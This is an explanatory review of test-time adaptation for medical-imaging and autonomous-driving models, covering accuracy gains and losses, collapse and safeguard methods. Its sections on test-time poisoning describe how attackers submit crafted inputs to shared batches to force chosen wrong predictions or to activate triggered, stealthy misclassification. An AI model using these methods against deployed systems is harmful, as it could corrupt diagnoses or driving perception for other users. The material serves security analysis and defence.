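# Accuracy and security when deployed models adapt: medical imaging and autonomous driving

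## Why deployed models are adapted and why this can be exploited

Developers ordinarily train a machine-learning model on examples with known answers, test it, and then leave it unchanged. After release, the model often receives inputs unlike those examples, and its accuracy falls. Test-time adaptation tries to recover the lost accuracy by adjusting the model to the new inputs, which are unlabelled, meaning that no one has supplied the right answers for them. This gives anyone who supplies inputs some influence over the model and, where many people share one model, over other people's results.

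Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to show how an attacker could abuse that influence, and they described the resulting choice as a trade-off between utility and security. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, argued that developers should settle this trade-off and put defences in place before they use adaptation where the stakes are high. This applies to both medical imaging and autonomous driving, where conditions change often and a wrong output can injure someone.

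### A new scanner and a foggy road

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In a hospital, the most common cause is buying a different scanner.

In *The Impact of Domain Shift on Left and Right Ventricle Segmentation*, Ugurlu, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2021) measured how changes in scanner and disease affect a segmentation model, which outlines an organ on a scan. They used 1,373 heart MRI examinations from one London hospital trust, made on two Siemens and two Philips scanners and all outlined by hand by a cardiologist. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. For the right ventricle at its fullest, the mean score was 0.888 when training and test scans came from the same scanner and 0.790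 when they did not. The left ventricle's score fell only from 0.944 to 0.937, and a change in the patients' disease made no significant difference.

The standard deviation of those right-ventricle scores also rose from 0.057 to 0.214, which suggests that many outlines stayed usable while some were much worse than the mean implies. The loss also depends on the direction of the change. A model trained on diseased hearts from a Philips scanner scored 0.677 on healthy hearts from a Siemens scanner, while the model trained on those Siemens scans scored 0.872 on the Philips scans, so a hospital can't infer the effect of one change from the effect of the reverse. *When Online Adaptation Hurts* (Huang, 2026) gives a more recent example that includes other vendors, in which an unchanged model trained on Siemens heart scans scored 0.791 on Philips images, 0.751 on GE and 0.727 on Canon. Huang calls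 the paper a research draft and gives no uncertainty intervals, so the ranking of vendors may not hold elsewhere.

Fog is a different sort of shift because it destroys information as well as changing how things look. Mohamed and Huang (2026) explain in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that the droplets scatter and absorb light, which washes out colour and contrast in a camera image. The droplets also weaken the pulses of a lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance, and reflect some of them back early, so phantom points appear near the car.

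Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, added simulated fog to real driving images. In their simulation, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is e^(−βD), where D is the distance in metres and β is the density of the fog. At their thickest setting, β = 0.12, about 9% of the light from an object 20 metres away reaches the camera. A detector trained on clear images found 36.3% of the labelled objects within 100 metres in clear weather and 7.6% in that fog. The same kind of detector trained on the thickest fog found 23.2% there. A good part of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and use, and a better-matched model can recover that part. Much of the rest presumably can't be recovered, because the camera no longer records the necessary information.

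Real fog can have a much smaller effect. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in real bad weather. They measured mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that are not there. It dropped by at most 3% in fog, although the drop for pedestrians was 9% to 13%. At night it dropped by 50% to 63%.

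The two studies probably disagree because their fogs differ. By the conversion that Mohamed and Huang use, visibility in metres is roughly 3/β, so visibility is about 25 metres in Chaar and Weidl's thickest fog and only about 100 metres in their "light" fog. Mahin and colleagues also had just 490 foggy images, from a different collection than the clear ones, and an easier mix of scenes in the foggy images may hide some of the accuracy loss. Fog is still a useful example of a shift, though darkness may reduce accuracy more.

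### The frozen model and three speeds of adaptation

A frozen model keeps the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) and normalisation statistics (the means and variances its layers use to rescale their internal values). It therefore always gives the same answer to the same image, whatever else it has processed in between. Operators can still improve its predictions somewhat without changing the model. In test-time augmentation, for example, they average its predictions over flipped and rescaled copies of an image.

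The quickest alternative is to adapt at every batch, the group of inputs that a model processes together. Wu and colleagues used batches of 200 images. The simplest method replaces the means and variances from training with those of the current batch, and others also change some of the weights. Many of them keep each change for later inputs, which makes the adaptation continual. Nobody has to label data or wait. Even without an attacker, this risks what Huang describes as a feedback loop, in which uncertain predictions guide an update and the updated model then makes the predictions that guide the next one.

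Single-case adaptation is a more cautious approach that adjusts the model to one patient's scan and resets it after the prediction. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) applies this to breast MRI. Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse than those that adapt to a batch. They excluded single-case methods from their attacks because each prediction is independent, so one user's input cannot affect another user's result.

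The slowest way to adapt a deployed model is a reviewed update. Developers collect data from the new scanner or in the new weather, train a new version offline, and test it before releasing it. A regulator can examine that version before any patient depends on it. The gains can be large. Ugurlu and colleagues trained one model on data from 1,064 patients across three scanners. It matched the best single-scanner models and also did well on a fourth scanner that had contributed no training data.

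Collecting the data is the hard part. Mohamed and Huang could simulate fog on 270,000 training images, but they assembled only 1,140 images of real fog, with 3,362 labelled objects. Collection in fog is hard to plan, and fog leaves fewer cars and pedestrians on the streets for a detector to learn from. Until the model is updated, it keeps making the same errors. Live adaptation appeals to developers mostly because it avoids this wait.

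### Measuring utility and security

Utility here means accuracy on shifted data. The usual measure is the error rate for classifiers, which assign one label to each image, and the Dice score for outlines. Adaptation can improve or worsen either measure. On brain-tumour MRI, the best method in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) raised the average Dice score by 12.2%, to 0.6675, but on Huang's heart scans all five adaptation methods scored lower on average than the frozen model.

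Security means how far an attacker can change the model's outputs, and researchers measure it in two ways, depending on the attacker's goal.

Attack success rate is a suitable measure for an attack on one particular input. Wu and colleagues counted each batch as one attempt. They picked one non-malicious image at random, chose a wrong label for it, let the attacker add images to the batch, and checked whether the model gave the chosen label. The success rate is the share of attempts in which it did, over 750 attempts on smaller images and 375 on larger ones.

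Added error is a suitable measure for an attack meant to affect everybody. It is the error rate on inputs the attacker doesn't control when there is an attack, minus the error rate when there isn't. In one of Rifat and colleagues' tests, where the attacker controlled a fifth of each batch, the error rate rose from about 20% to about 39%, an added error of 19 percentage points.

These measures cannot be converted into each other. An attack that only has to make one answer per batch wrong can succeed nine times in ten and barely change the overall error rate. Added error is measured against the adapting model when it is not under attack, so deciding whether to adapt at all also requires the frozen model's error rate on the same inputs. If adaptation lowers the error rate by ten points on ordinary days and an attack raises it by nineteen, the decision depends on how often attacks happen, which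 neither measure includes.

### What an attacker may want, know and reach

Most research on fooling image models concerns evasion, in which someone alters an input so that the model misreads it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of altered stop signs that a model classifies as speed-limit signs. If the model is frozen, the attack affects only the result for the altered input. For example, if a person tampers with their own scan, the model misreads that scan, but the next patient's result does not change.

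In test-time poisoning, an attacker changes an adapting model's prediction for a victim's image without altering that image. The attacker submits other images in the same batch, and the model adjusts to the whole batch, which changes its prediction for the victim's image. NIST's taxonomy places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, after training has ended. A model that keeps adapting during deployment blurs that boundary, because an attacker can do by submitting inputs what would otherwise require access to the training data.

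An attacker may try to force a chosen wrong answer on a chosen input (a targeted attack) or to raise the error rate on all benign inputs (an indiscriminate attack). Wu and colleagues also tried a stealthy targeted attack that keeps the other answers in the batch correct. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack meant to be even harder to notice. Operators of an adapting model have no correct labels during use, so they can't measure its accuracy directly, but they would notice if one answer suddenly became very common. The attack therefore redirects only inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch on a photographed object, and is designed to keep the overall mix of answers looking normal.

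Knowledge matters as much as intent. A white-box attacker knows the model's current weights, after all the adapting it has done so far. A grey-box attacker knows only the architecture and the initial weights, which is a modest assumption when the developer started from a model that anyone can download. The three studies assume quite different attackers:

| Study | Goal | Weights known | Sees other users' inputs | Needs correct labels |
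|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One chosen answer, or errors for everyone | Current | Yes | For the indiscriminate and stealthy versions |
| Rifat and colleagues | Errors for everyone | Current in the main tests, initial in a second set | Yes | No |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | A chosen answer for inputs with a trigger | Initial | No | No |

Wu and colleagues justify their strong assumptions by supposing that the attacker is an insider. Rifat and colleagues object that even an insider would not have the correct labels, because nobody has them when the model is in use, and they designed an attack that works without them. Nguyen and Nguyen list that attack among those that need no access to user data. This seems to understate the access it needs, because the algorithm as published by Rifat and colleagues takes the whole batch as input, including other people's images.

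All three attackers also need to get their inputs into the same batch as the victim's or, if the model carries its changes forward, earlier in the stream. Nguyen and Nguyen assume a shared service that mixes inputs from many sources. This assumption suits an online image classifier, but it fits a hospital's own server less obviously and a single car even less so.

### The images behind most attack results

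Nearly all the published attack figures come from three sets of artificially damaged photographs: CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C from standard collections of labelled pictures. They wrote programs for 15 kinds of damage, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy image compression, and applied each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of every test picture, all with known labels. They asked researchers not to train on the damaged pictures, so that a test would show how a model performs in conditions it was not trained on.

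The sets suit work on adaptation because the shift is controlled and anyone can repeat the experiment. Hendrycks and Dietterich originally intended them to measure average-case robustness, meaning accuracy under damage that nobody chose with the model in mind. An attack, by contrast, is a worst case, in which someone searches for the inputs that do the most harm. The attack studies combine the two by applying the standard damage to the ordinary images in a batch and changes designed for the attack to the attacker's images.

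Figures from different papers are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. With the same adaptation method and no attack, Wu and colleagues report an error rate of 10.7% on CIFAR-10-C, while Rifat and colleagues report 20.0%. Wu and colleagues tested only the middle level of severity, whereas Rifat and colleagues tested all five and used a different network. It is therefore safest to compare attacks using results from the same paper.

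None of the three sets contains medical scans or driving scenes. CIFAR pictures are thumbnails of single objects, and ImageNet is a general collection of photographs. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud texture laid over the picture, so it does not thicken with distance as real fog does. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), a later paper on poisoning models that adapt separately for each client, also relies on "standard corrupted benchmarks" for its claim that a few bad inputs are enough.

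Segmentation also differs from classification as a task. A classifier gives one label per image, so a targeted attack either produces the chosen label or fails. A segmentation model labels every pixel, and an attacker might want only to move the edge of a tumour by a centimetre. Attack success rate, as these papers define it, would not measure that kind of change.

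## How a model updates itself on unlabelled images

Most test-time adaptation methods for images build on *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which adapts a trained network to a stream of new images without labels or access to the training data. Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. It recomputes their statistics from the incoming images and adjusts a few of their parameters, which make up less than 1% of the model's weights.

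### One adaptation step

Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images for ImageNet. Each batch passes through the network layer by layer. At each normalisation layer, the network computes the mean and variance of its internal values over the 64 images and uses them in place of the ones from training. The last layer outputs a prediction for each image. After making these predictions, the network measures how uncertain they were, calculates which small changes to the adjustable weights would have made them less uncertain, and makes those changes, which take effect from the next batch.

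An image can therefore affect the results for other images in two ways. It changes the statistics used for the rest of its batch, and it changes the weights used for every later batch until someone resets the model. Wu and colleagues describe a variant in which the model updates its weights before it predicts, so both changes affect the current batch.

### Replacing the training statistics

A normalisation layer treats each channel separately. A channel is one of the features that the network computes at every position in an image, such as the strength of an edge at a certain angle. For a value x in a channel, batch normalisation computes

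x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), and then y = a·x̂ + b.

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale a and the shift b in training. During training, the layer also computes μ and σ² from each batch and stores their running averages (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, *UNISELF*). A frozen model uses those stored averages, while an adapting model recomputes μ and σ² from the images it is processing and keeps a and b, at least at first.

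For example, a channel's values might have had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training. Three images from a new, brighter scanner give values of 10, 14 and 18. The frozen layer turns the middle value into (14 − 10)/2 = 2, which was rare in training, so the later layers respond as they would to something unusual. Using the batch's own mean of 14 removes the shift, and the same value becomes 0, which is ordinary.

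Replacing the third image with one that gives 30 raises the batch mean to 18 and the standard deviation from about 3.3 to 8.6. The middle image's value therefore drops from 0 to −0.46, although the image itself is unchanged. Real layers average over many more images and over every position in each, so one ordinary image usually changes the result much less.

Updating the statistics alone can recover a lot of accuracy. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that a frozen network misclassified 75.6% of images with the most severe fog in ImageNet-C. Using batch statistics reduced the error to 51.5%, and Tent, which also adjusts a and b, reduced it to 42.5%.

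Many newer networks replace batch normalisation with group normalisation or with layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers. Both compute their statistics within a single image, so the other images in the batch don't affect them. In these networks, one image can affect the prediction for another only through weight updates.

### Entropy and pseudo-labels

To adjust its weights, a model needs a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Without labels, Tent uses the entropy of the model's own predictions:

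H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. With two classes, the highest value is 0.693 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

If an update moves a two-class prediction from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), its entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.325. The entropy loss improves by the same amount whether or not the favoured class is correct, because the formula doesn't use the true label. The update raises the probability of the correct answer if the first class is correct. If the second is correct, it lowers that probability from 0.4 to 0.1, and the loss that developers use when they have labels, −ln of the true class's probability, would rise from 0.92 to 2.30.

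On a single image with two classes, a small step that lowers entropy can only make the model more confident in its current answer. The probability of one class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is that class's score minus the other's. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), so a small downhill step always moves z further from zero. Entropy minimisation can correct mistakes only because all images share the same weights, so an update determined mostly by confident images may move a doubtful image to the other class.

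Tent relies on confident predictions being right more often than doubtful ones. Wang and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100-C and found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. Across all of ImageNet-C, Tent reached an error rate of 44.0%, against 49.9% for updating only the normalisation statistics. But when they tested a network trained on handwritten digits on photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

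Low entropy at the end of adaptation is also poor evidence that adaptation worked. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of one entropy-based method on the same blurred images, with only the random seed changed. One run ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, while the other ended with a slightly lower entropy of 0.241 but an accuracy of only 34.6%.

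A closely related technique uses the model's own prediction as a pseudo-label in place of the missing label. A hard pseudo-label keeps only the most probable class, so (0.6, 0.4) becomes (1, 0), while a soft one keeps the probabilities. Wang, Fink and colleagues point out in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) that training a model towards its own current prediction amounts to entropy minimisation. The two methods differ only when the pseudo-labels come from another source, such as a second copy of the model.

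### How adaptation fails without an attacker

Standard tests make adaptation fairly easy, because the images arrive shuffled, many at a time, and all with the same type of damage. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, studied streams that lack these properties and traced much of the resulting trouble to batch normalisation.

The mean of a small batch is a noisy estimate of the mean over all images from the new source. With a batch of one, the layer subtracts the image's own average, which may help identify the object. In the 2022 experiments by Niu and colleagues, Tent with a batch size of one classified 0.1% of very noisy ImageNet images correctly, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The frozen network classified only 2.2% correctly, so adaptation could not have reduced accuracy by much in that test. With larger batches,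 Tent classified more than 28% of the same images correctly.

Mixed conditions cause a similar problem, because an average over foggy and blurred images describes neither group well. When Niu and colleagues shuffled all 15 kinds of damage together at the highest severity, Tent cut accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%. At the middle severity, it raised accuracy slightly, from 39.8% to 41.5%.

Successive frames of a driving video create a subtler difficulty because the same kinds of object dominate neighbouring frames (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, 2026). According to *NOTE* (2022), normalising over a batch assumes that the average cancels out what is peculiar to each image and leaves only the effect of the conditions. If every frame shows the same queue of lorries, the features of lorries become part of the average, and the layer subtracts information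 that the model needs to recognise them. *NOTE* starts from the training statistics and corrects them for each image separately, without switching completely to those of the batch.

A skewed mix of classes has the same effect even when the images are unrelated, for example in a screening clinic where nearly every scan is healthy. It also skews the loss, because most of the predictions that the update makes more confident come from the common class.

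The most serious failure is the feedback loop Huang warned of, which can carry an early mistake into every later update. In a 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues ran Tent through the 15 kinds of image damage in CIFAR-100-C one after another, without resetting it. Its error rate was 37.2% on the first kind and 90.4% on the last. The frozen model's error rate on the last kind was 41.2%, so that damage was not especially hard to handle. Tent beat the frozen model on the first two kinds, so a short test would have shown an improvement.

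Researchers call the end state model collapse, in which the model gives one answer, or very few, whatever the input. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, traced how it develops in medical images. They trained a classifier on breast tissue slides from one hospital and applied it to slides from two others, where about half the images showed tumour:

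| New hospital | Truly normal | Classified as normal before adaptation | Classified as normal after entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |

The same method corrected a mild bias but worsened a strong one until the model failed completely. Nielen and colleagues explain this by picturing the network's internal features as clusters of points, one for each class, with a fixed boundary between them. The shift to Hospital 5 had already moved more than half of the tumour images across the boundary into the normal cluster. Entropy minimisation then tightens each cluster, whether or not the images in it belong there, and pulls in nearby images that the model is uncertain about, so the next batch of predictions is even more lopsided.

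They found the same pattern in photographs. On heavily fogged ImageNet images, the unadapted model labelled 25.5% as geysers, probably because fog resembles steam. After adaptation, it labelled 99.3% as geysers. This suggests that an operator can check for the problem by counting how often the model predicts each class before switching adaptation on. A strange mix is a warning, although without labels the operator can't be certain it is wrong.

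A collapsed model doesn't recover by itself. In 2023, Niu and colleagues measured the size of the updates during collapse and found that it jumped suddenly, then fell almost to zero. By then the model was giving the same answer with near-total confidence, so its entropy was already about as low as possible and minimising the loss barely changed the model. Networks with group or layer normalisation were more stable in these tests, but they could still collapse when the shift was severe.

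### Keeping the updates under control

Much of the work since Tent has tried to keep its gains while preventing this runaway process. One approach is to update the model only on selected images. EATA, which Niu and colleagues introduced in 2022, ignores any image whose entropy is above 0.4 × ln C, where C is the number of classes, and gives more weight to the remaining images with the most confident predictions. It also skips images whose predictions closely resemble the running average of predictions for images already used. On very noisy ImageNet images, the first filter cut Tent's error rate from 71.6% to 65.7%. Adding the second lowered it only to 65.0%, but together the filters cut the number of images used for updates from 50,000 to about 19,000.

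That threshold depends heavily on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes it is 2.76 nats, which lets through fairly uncertain predictions. With two classes it is 0.277 nats, so even a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) is too uncertain, and the top probability must be above roughly 0.92 to pass. Filtering can't remove confident mistakes, and Nielen and colleagues object that it wastes data when data is scarce, as it often is in medicine.

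EATA's other safeguard protects what the model could do before adaptation. It penalises changes to each weight in proportion to an estimate of how much the model's performance on ordinary images depends on that weight. Without this penalty, Tent lost accuracy on undamaged images too, and in a long run its accuracy on them fell towards zero. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The estimate requires a few hundred unlabelled images like those in training, which an operator may not have. *RDumb* (2023) notes that EATA's published code used clean ImageNet validation images for this, although the method is supposed to work without access to the training distribution.

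SAR (Niu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the entropy filter and also looks for weights where small changes barely affect the entropy, so that one bad update does less harm. It trains the model to lower entropy but treats a very low average as a sign of collapse, and restores the original weights when that happens. The follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), reports that this reset raised a transformer's average accuracy from 54.5% to 58.2% on streams with a heavily skewed class mix, and from 55.7% to 56.4% with batches of one. Most of the stability came from the other components, and the reset mattered in a few very hard cases.

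CoTTA, the method in the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The teacher supplies soft pseudo-labels, the student trains on them, and the teacher's weights then move a little towards the student's:

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × student.

With α = 0.999, a common choice, each update moves the teacher's weights a thousandth of the way towards the student's, so a single bad batch has little effect on the labels. When the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher also averages its predictions over altered copies of that image (32 in the CIFAR tests). After each update, CoTTA resets about 1% of the student's weights, chosen at random, to their original values. On CIFAR-10-C, continual Tent had an error rate of 20.7%. The averaged teacher reduced this to 18.3%, adding the altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and adding the partial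 restoration reduced it to 16.2%. *CTTA-T* (2025), which adapts models that process text, applies the restoration to the teacher instead, to avoid disturbing the weights that produce the predictions.

Averaging slows the feedback loop down but does not break it. If you expand the formula, the original model's share in the teacher after n updates is αⁿ. With α = 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested what this means in practice. They used CoTTA's basic training loss without its other safeguards, and compared an averaged teacher with one whose weights never change. The figures are the students' accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity:

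| Model | Usual sequence | Same sequence 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% |

The usual test is too short to reveal the problem. An even slower teacher, with α = 0.9999, gave better results than the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions of one sequence but much worse results over 100. A developer who tunes α must therefore guess how long the model will run, which is unnecessary with a fixed teacher.

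Other recent work tries to correct the lopsided predictions directly. Nielen and colleagues divide each image's loss by the share of recent predictions that went to the same class. At Hospital 5, where 85% of predictions were "normal", each of those images would start with a weight of 0.59 and each "tumour" image with 3.33, which keeps the "normal" images from dominating the update. This prevented collapse in their tests. However, the weights are the same whether a class is rare because the model is biased or because the disease is rare. If the disease is rare, a few false alarms could have a large effect on the updates. *CAMA* (2026) addresses the same bias in models trained on both images and text by adding a term to the loss that discourages predictions from concentrating in one class. It also offers a proof that the combined loss can't lead to collapse.

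*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several more methods. SPA trains the model to give a degraded copy of an image the same answer as the original, and REM does something similar while masking more and more of the image. Both methods rely less on any single confident answer, but they fail if the degradation or masking removes important detail, which seems a real danger with small lesions. COME replaces entropy with a loss that doesn't push weakly supported predictions towards certainty. SAR² and NCTTA instead work on the model's internal features and are designed to keep the classes from merging.

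### Continual and single-case adaptation

Almost everything above concerns continual adaptation. It differs from single-case adaptation in how much the model can learn and in who can affect a result:

| Method | Learns from | Keeps afterwards | Inputs that can affect a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New batch statistics only | The current batch | Nothing | Everything in the same batch |
| Continual adaptation | The current batch and all earlier ones | Changed weights | Everything earlier and, with batch statistics, everything in the same batch |
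| Single-case adaptation | One scan or image | Nothing | That scan or image alone |

Much of Tent's gain in accuracy comes from accumulating hundreds of small updates. Niu and colleagues tested a version that updates its weights on a batch, predicts, and then resets them. On severe fog its error rate was 53.2%, against 42.5% for Tent without the resets and 51.5% for new statistics alone. On all 15 kinds of damage, the version with resets did worse than new statistics alone, so a single update on 64 images is evidently of no use by itself.

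Methods that adapt to a single image compensate by doing more computation on it. MEMO makes 64 altered copies of the image, adjusts the model until its average prediction over them is more confident, and then discards the changes. It reduced the error rate in the same fog from the frozen model's 75.6% to 67.9%, a much smaller gain than Tent's, and required backpropagation through the network for 64 copies of every image.

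A medical scan gives a single-case method more information than a photograph does, because a segmentation model makes a prediction for every point in the scan. The lightest approach changes no weights. In *UNISELF*, which outlines multiple sclerosis lesions, Zhang and colleagues recompute the normalisation statistics for each slice of a patient's MRI. They also used single-image statistics in training, so the model's learned scales and shifts are already suited to such statistics.

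Qian, Lu and Zhang (2024), in *Adaptive wavelet‐VNet for single‐sample test time adaptation in medical image segmentation*, retrain part of the network on each scan. They warn that minimising entropy alone can lead the model to confidently label everything as background. Their method therefore adds a loss based on the expected shape of the organ, and another from a second network that has learned to repair poor outlines. Adapting to a single scan can still go wrong, but a bad update does not carry over to the next patient's scan.

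Some systems fall between these categories. Niu and colleagues suggest avoiding batches of one by keeping the most recent images in a sliding window and adapting to the whole window whenever a new image arrives. With 64 images in the window, Tent's accuracy on very noisy images rose from 0.1% to 29.5%. A hospital could run this on one scan at a time and might describe it as adapting to each patient, but the previous 63 patients' scans would still affect the result.

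## Accuracy gained and lost in medical imaging

Test-time adaptation helps most on scans where the frozen model fails badly, and often changes little or does some harm where that model already works. Results vary widely between methods and types of image, so a gain at one hospital is weak evidence of a gain at another.

### Twenty methods on seven types of image

*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* presents MedSeg-TTA, a comparison of twenty adaptation methods for outlining organs, tumours and other structures. Every method starts with a standard U-Net trained on one dataset and must adapt it to a second dataset, which has the same task but comes from different equipment, hospitals or patients.

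| Image and task | Original dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, tumour | 1,350 cases from many centres | 60 cases from sub-Saharan Africa |
| CT, liver | 131 scans from several institutions | 20 scans from a French centre |
| Retinal photographs, eye structures | 454 images | 290 images from the Middle East |
| Ultrasound, thyroid nodule | 2,879 images | 637 images from one device |
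| Pathology, bowel glands | 14,015 image patches | 2,208 image patches |
| Skin photographs, melanoma | 2,000 images | 200 images from a Lisbon hospital |
| Chest X-ray, lungs | 662 images from Shenzhen | 138 images from the United States |

The benchmark groups the methods into four families of five methods each. Input-level methods alter the new image to look more like the training images. Feature-level methods are meant to make the network's internal values depend less on where an image came from. Output-level methods, which include Tent, update the model using its own predictions. Prior-based methods use general knowledge, such as the expected shape of an organ. The next table gives average Dice scores. The original score was measured on a fifth of the original data, which was held out from training.

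| Image | Original data | New data, no adaptation | Input-level | Feature-level | Output-level | Prior-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.7049 | 0.5951 | 0.6411 | 0.6269 | 0.6399 | 0.6395 |
| CT | 0.8949 | 0.6595 | 0.7156 | 0.6874 | 0.7240 | 0.6969 |
| Retina | 0.9550 | 0.8951 | 0.9075 | 0.9000 | 0.9051 | 0.8981 |
| Ultrasound | 0.7215 | 0.4811 | 0.5757 | 0.5539 | 0.5235 | 0.5776 |
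| Pathology | 0.8360 | 0.8026 | 0.8107 | 0.7930 | 0.8008 | 0.7981 |
| Skin | 0.9280 | 0.8532 | 0.8672 | 0.8404 | 0.8606 | 0.8526 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.9557 | 0.9093 | 0.9308 | 0.9194 | 0.9284 | 0.9285 |

The best family recovered between about a fifth and just under half of the lost accuracy, depending on the type of image. Three families lowered the score in pathology and two lowered it on skin images, so five of these 28 averages contradict the paper's conclusion that all four families beat the unadapted model.

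Scores also varied widely between methods in the same family. Input-level methods raised the average ultrasound score from 0.481 to 0.576, but about three-quarters of that gain came from SFDA-FSM, which changes an image's coarse patterns of brightness and contrast. It scored 0.833, while the other four methods averaged 0.511. SFDA-FSM had the highest Dice score in five of the seven image types. Without it, the input-level family would also have averaged below the unadapted model on pathology and skin images.

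All twenty methods raised the Dice score on CT. In pathology, six raised it and fourteen lowered it (thirteen according to the paper's text). One method, SmaRT, ranked second of the twenty in ultrasound and last in pathology. A hospital without labelled scans of its own cannot reliably predict which of these results it would get.

For most image types, the output-level averages match those calculated from only four methods, and they appear to omit SmaRT. Including it would raise the output-level family's ultrasound score from 0.524 to 0.578 and lower its pathology score from 0.801 to 0.788, so the ranking of the families isn't reliable.

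The highest CT score, a listed Dice of 0.850 for the method DG-TTA, also fails an arithmetic check. The method's listed sensitivity (the share of the true liver that the outline covers) is 0.711, and its precision (the share of the outlined region that is liver) is 0.822. For any single scan, Dice is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, so the average Dice can't exceed 0.762 if all three figures come from the same scans and use the usual definitions.

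According to the paper, its standard network performs poorly on brain tumours even on the original data. A weak network leaves more room for improvement, so a hospital that already runs a stronger one may gain less.

### When a frozen model does better

MedSeg-TTA compares adaptation with a frozen model that processes each image once. Test-time augmentation is a fairer baseline, because it also uses extra computation on each image. Huang tested this on heart MRI by resizing each image to seven scales, flipping it in four ways and averaging the 28 predictions. This raised the average Dice score from 0.768 to 0.779. Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA all scored between 0.738 and 0.742, and replacing only the normalisation statistics gave 0.674.

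This is weak evidence by itself. Huang's draft has no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and it omits the adaptation methods' settings, so poor tuning could explain part of the accuracy they lost. The same 28-view set-up scores 0.7786 in one table and 0.7816 in others, a difference of more than a quarter of the reported gain.

Canon scans were an exception to the averages. On these scans, Tent and SAR both scored 0.761, compared with 0.727 for the frozen model and 0.740 for the 28 views. CoTTA scored below the frozen model by 0.004 on Philips scans, 0.035 on GE and 0.087 on Canon, and it processed them in that order. The widening gap looks like accumulating error, but differences between the scanners could also explain it. Only a run in another order could separate the two explanations.

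Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *HD-TTA*, tested a stronger network, trained on 1,251 adults with glioma, on 99 children with brain tumours. They measured Dice and HD95, the distance that 95% of the boundary errors do not exceed. The frozen network had a Dice score of 0.865 and an HD95 of 8.2 mm. Averaging its predictions over mirrored copies improved these to 0.870 and 6.6 mm. Adding SAR made both figures worse, at 0.859 and 7.6 mm, while TCA, which aligns the network's internal features, improved them slightly, to 0.874 and 6.4 mm. In this test, adaptation could therefore improve only slightly on a frozen network with averaged predictions.

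In *Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test on video from keyhole surgery, adding simulated blood, blur, smoke and low light, each at three levels of severity. They noticed that they had chosen their frozen model using the same videos they later tested it on, which could inflate its measured accuracy. They therefore retrained it, chose the best version using five videos and tested it on five others.

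The frozen model did better than the adapted one in 10 of the 12 conditions. But in the worst low light its Dice score was only 0.325, and adaptation raised it to 0.808. That gain of 0.48 would outweigh a loss of 0.04 in each of those ten conditions, so an average could favour adaptation even though the frozen model is usually more accurate. Since a simple brightness measurement can detect a dark picture, a system could use the frozen model in ordinary conditions and adapt only in the dark. Five videos with artificial damage are too few to show how often real operations would need adaptation.

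### Methods that decide when to change a prediction

If adaptation helps on some scans and harms others, an obvious improvement is to adapt only where it is likely to help, but those scans are difficult to recognise without labels.

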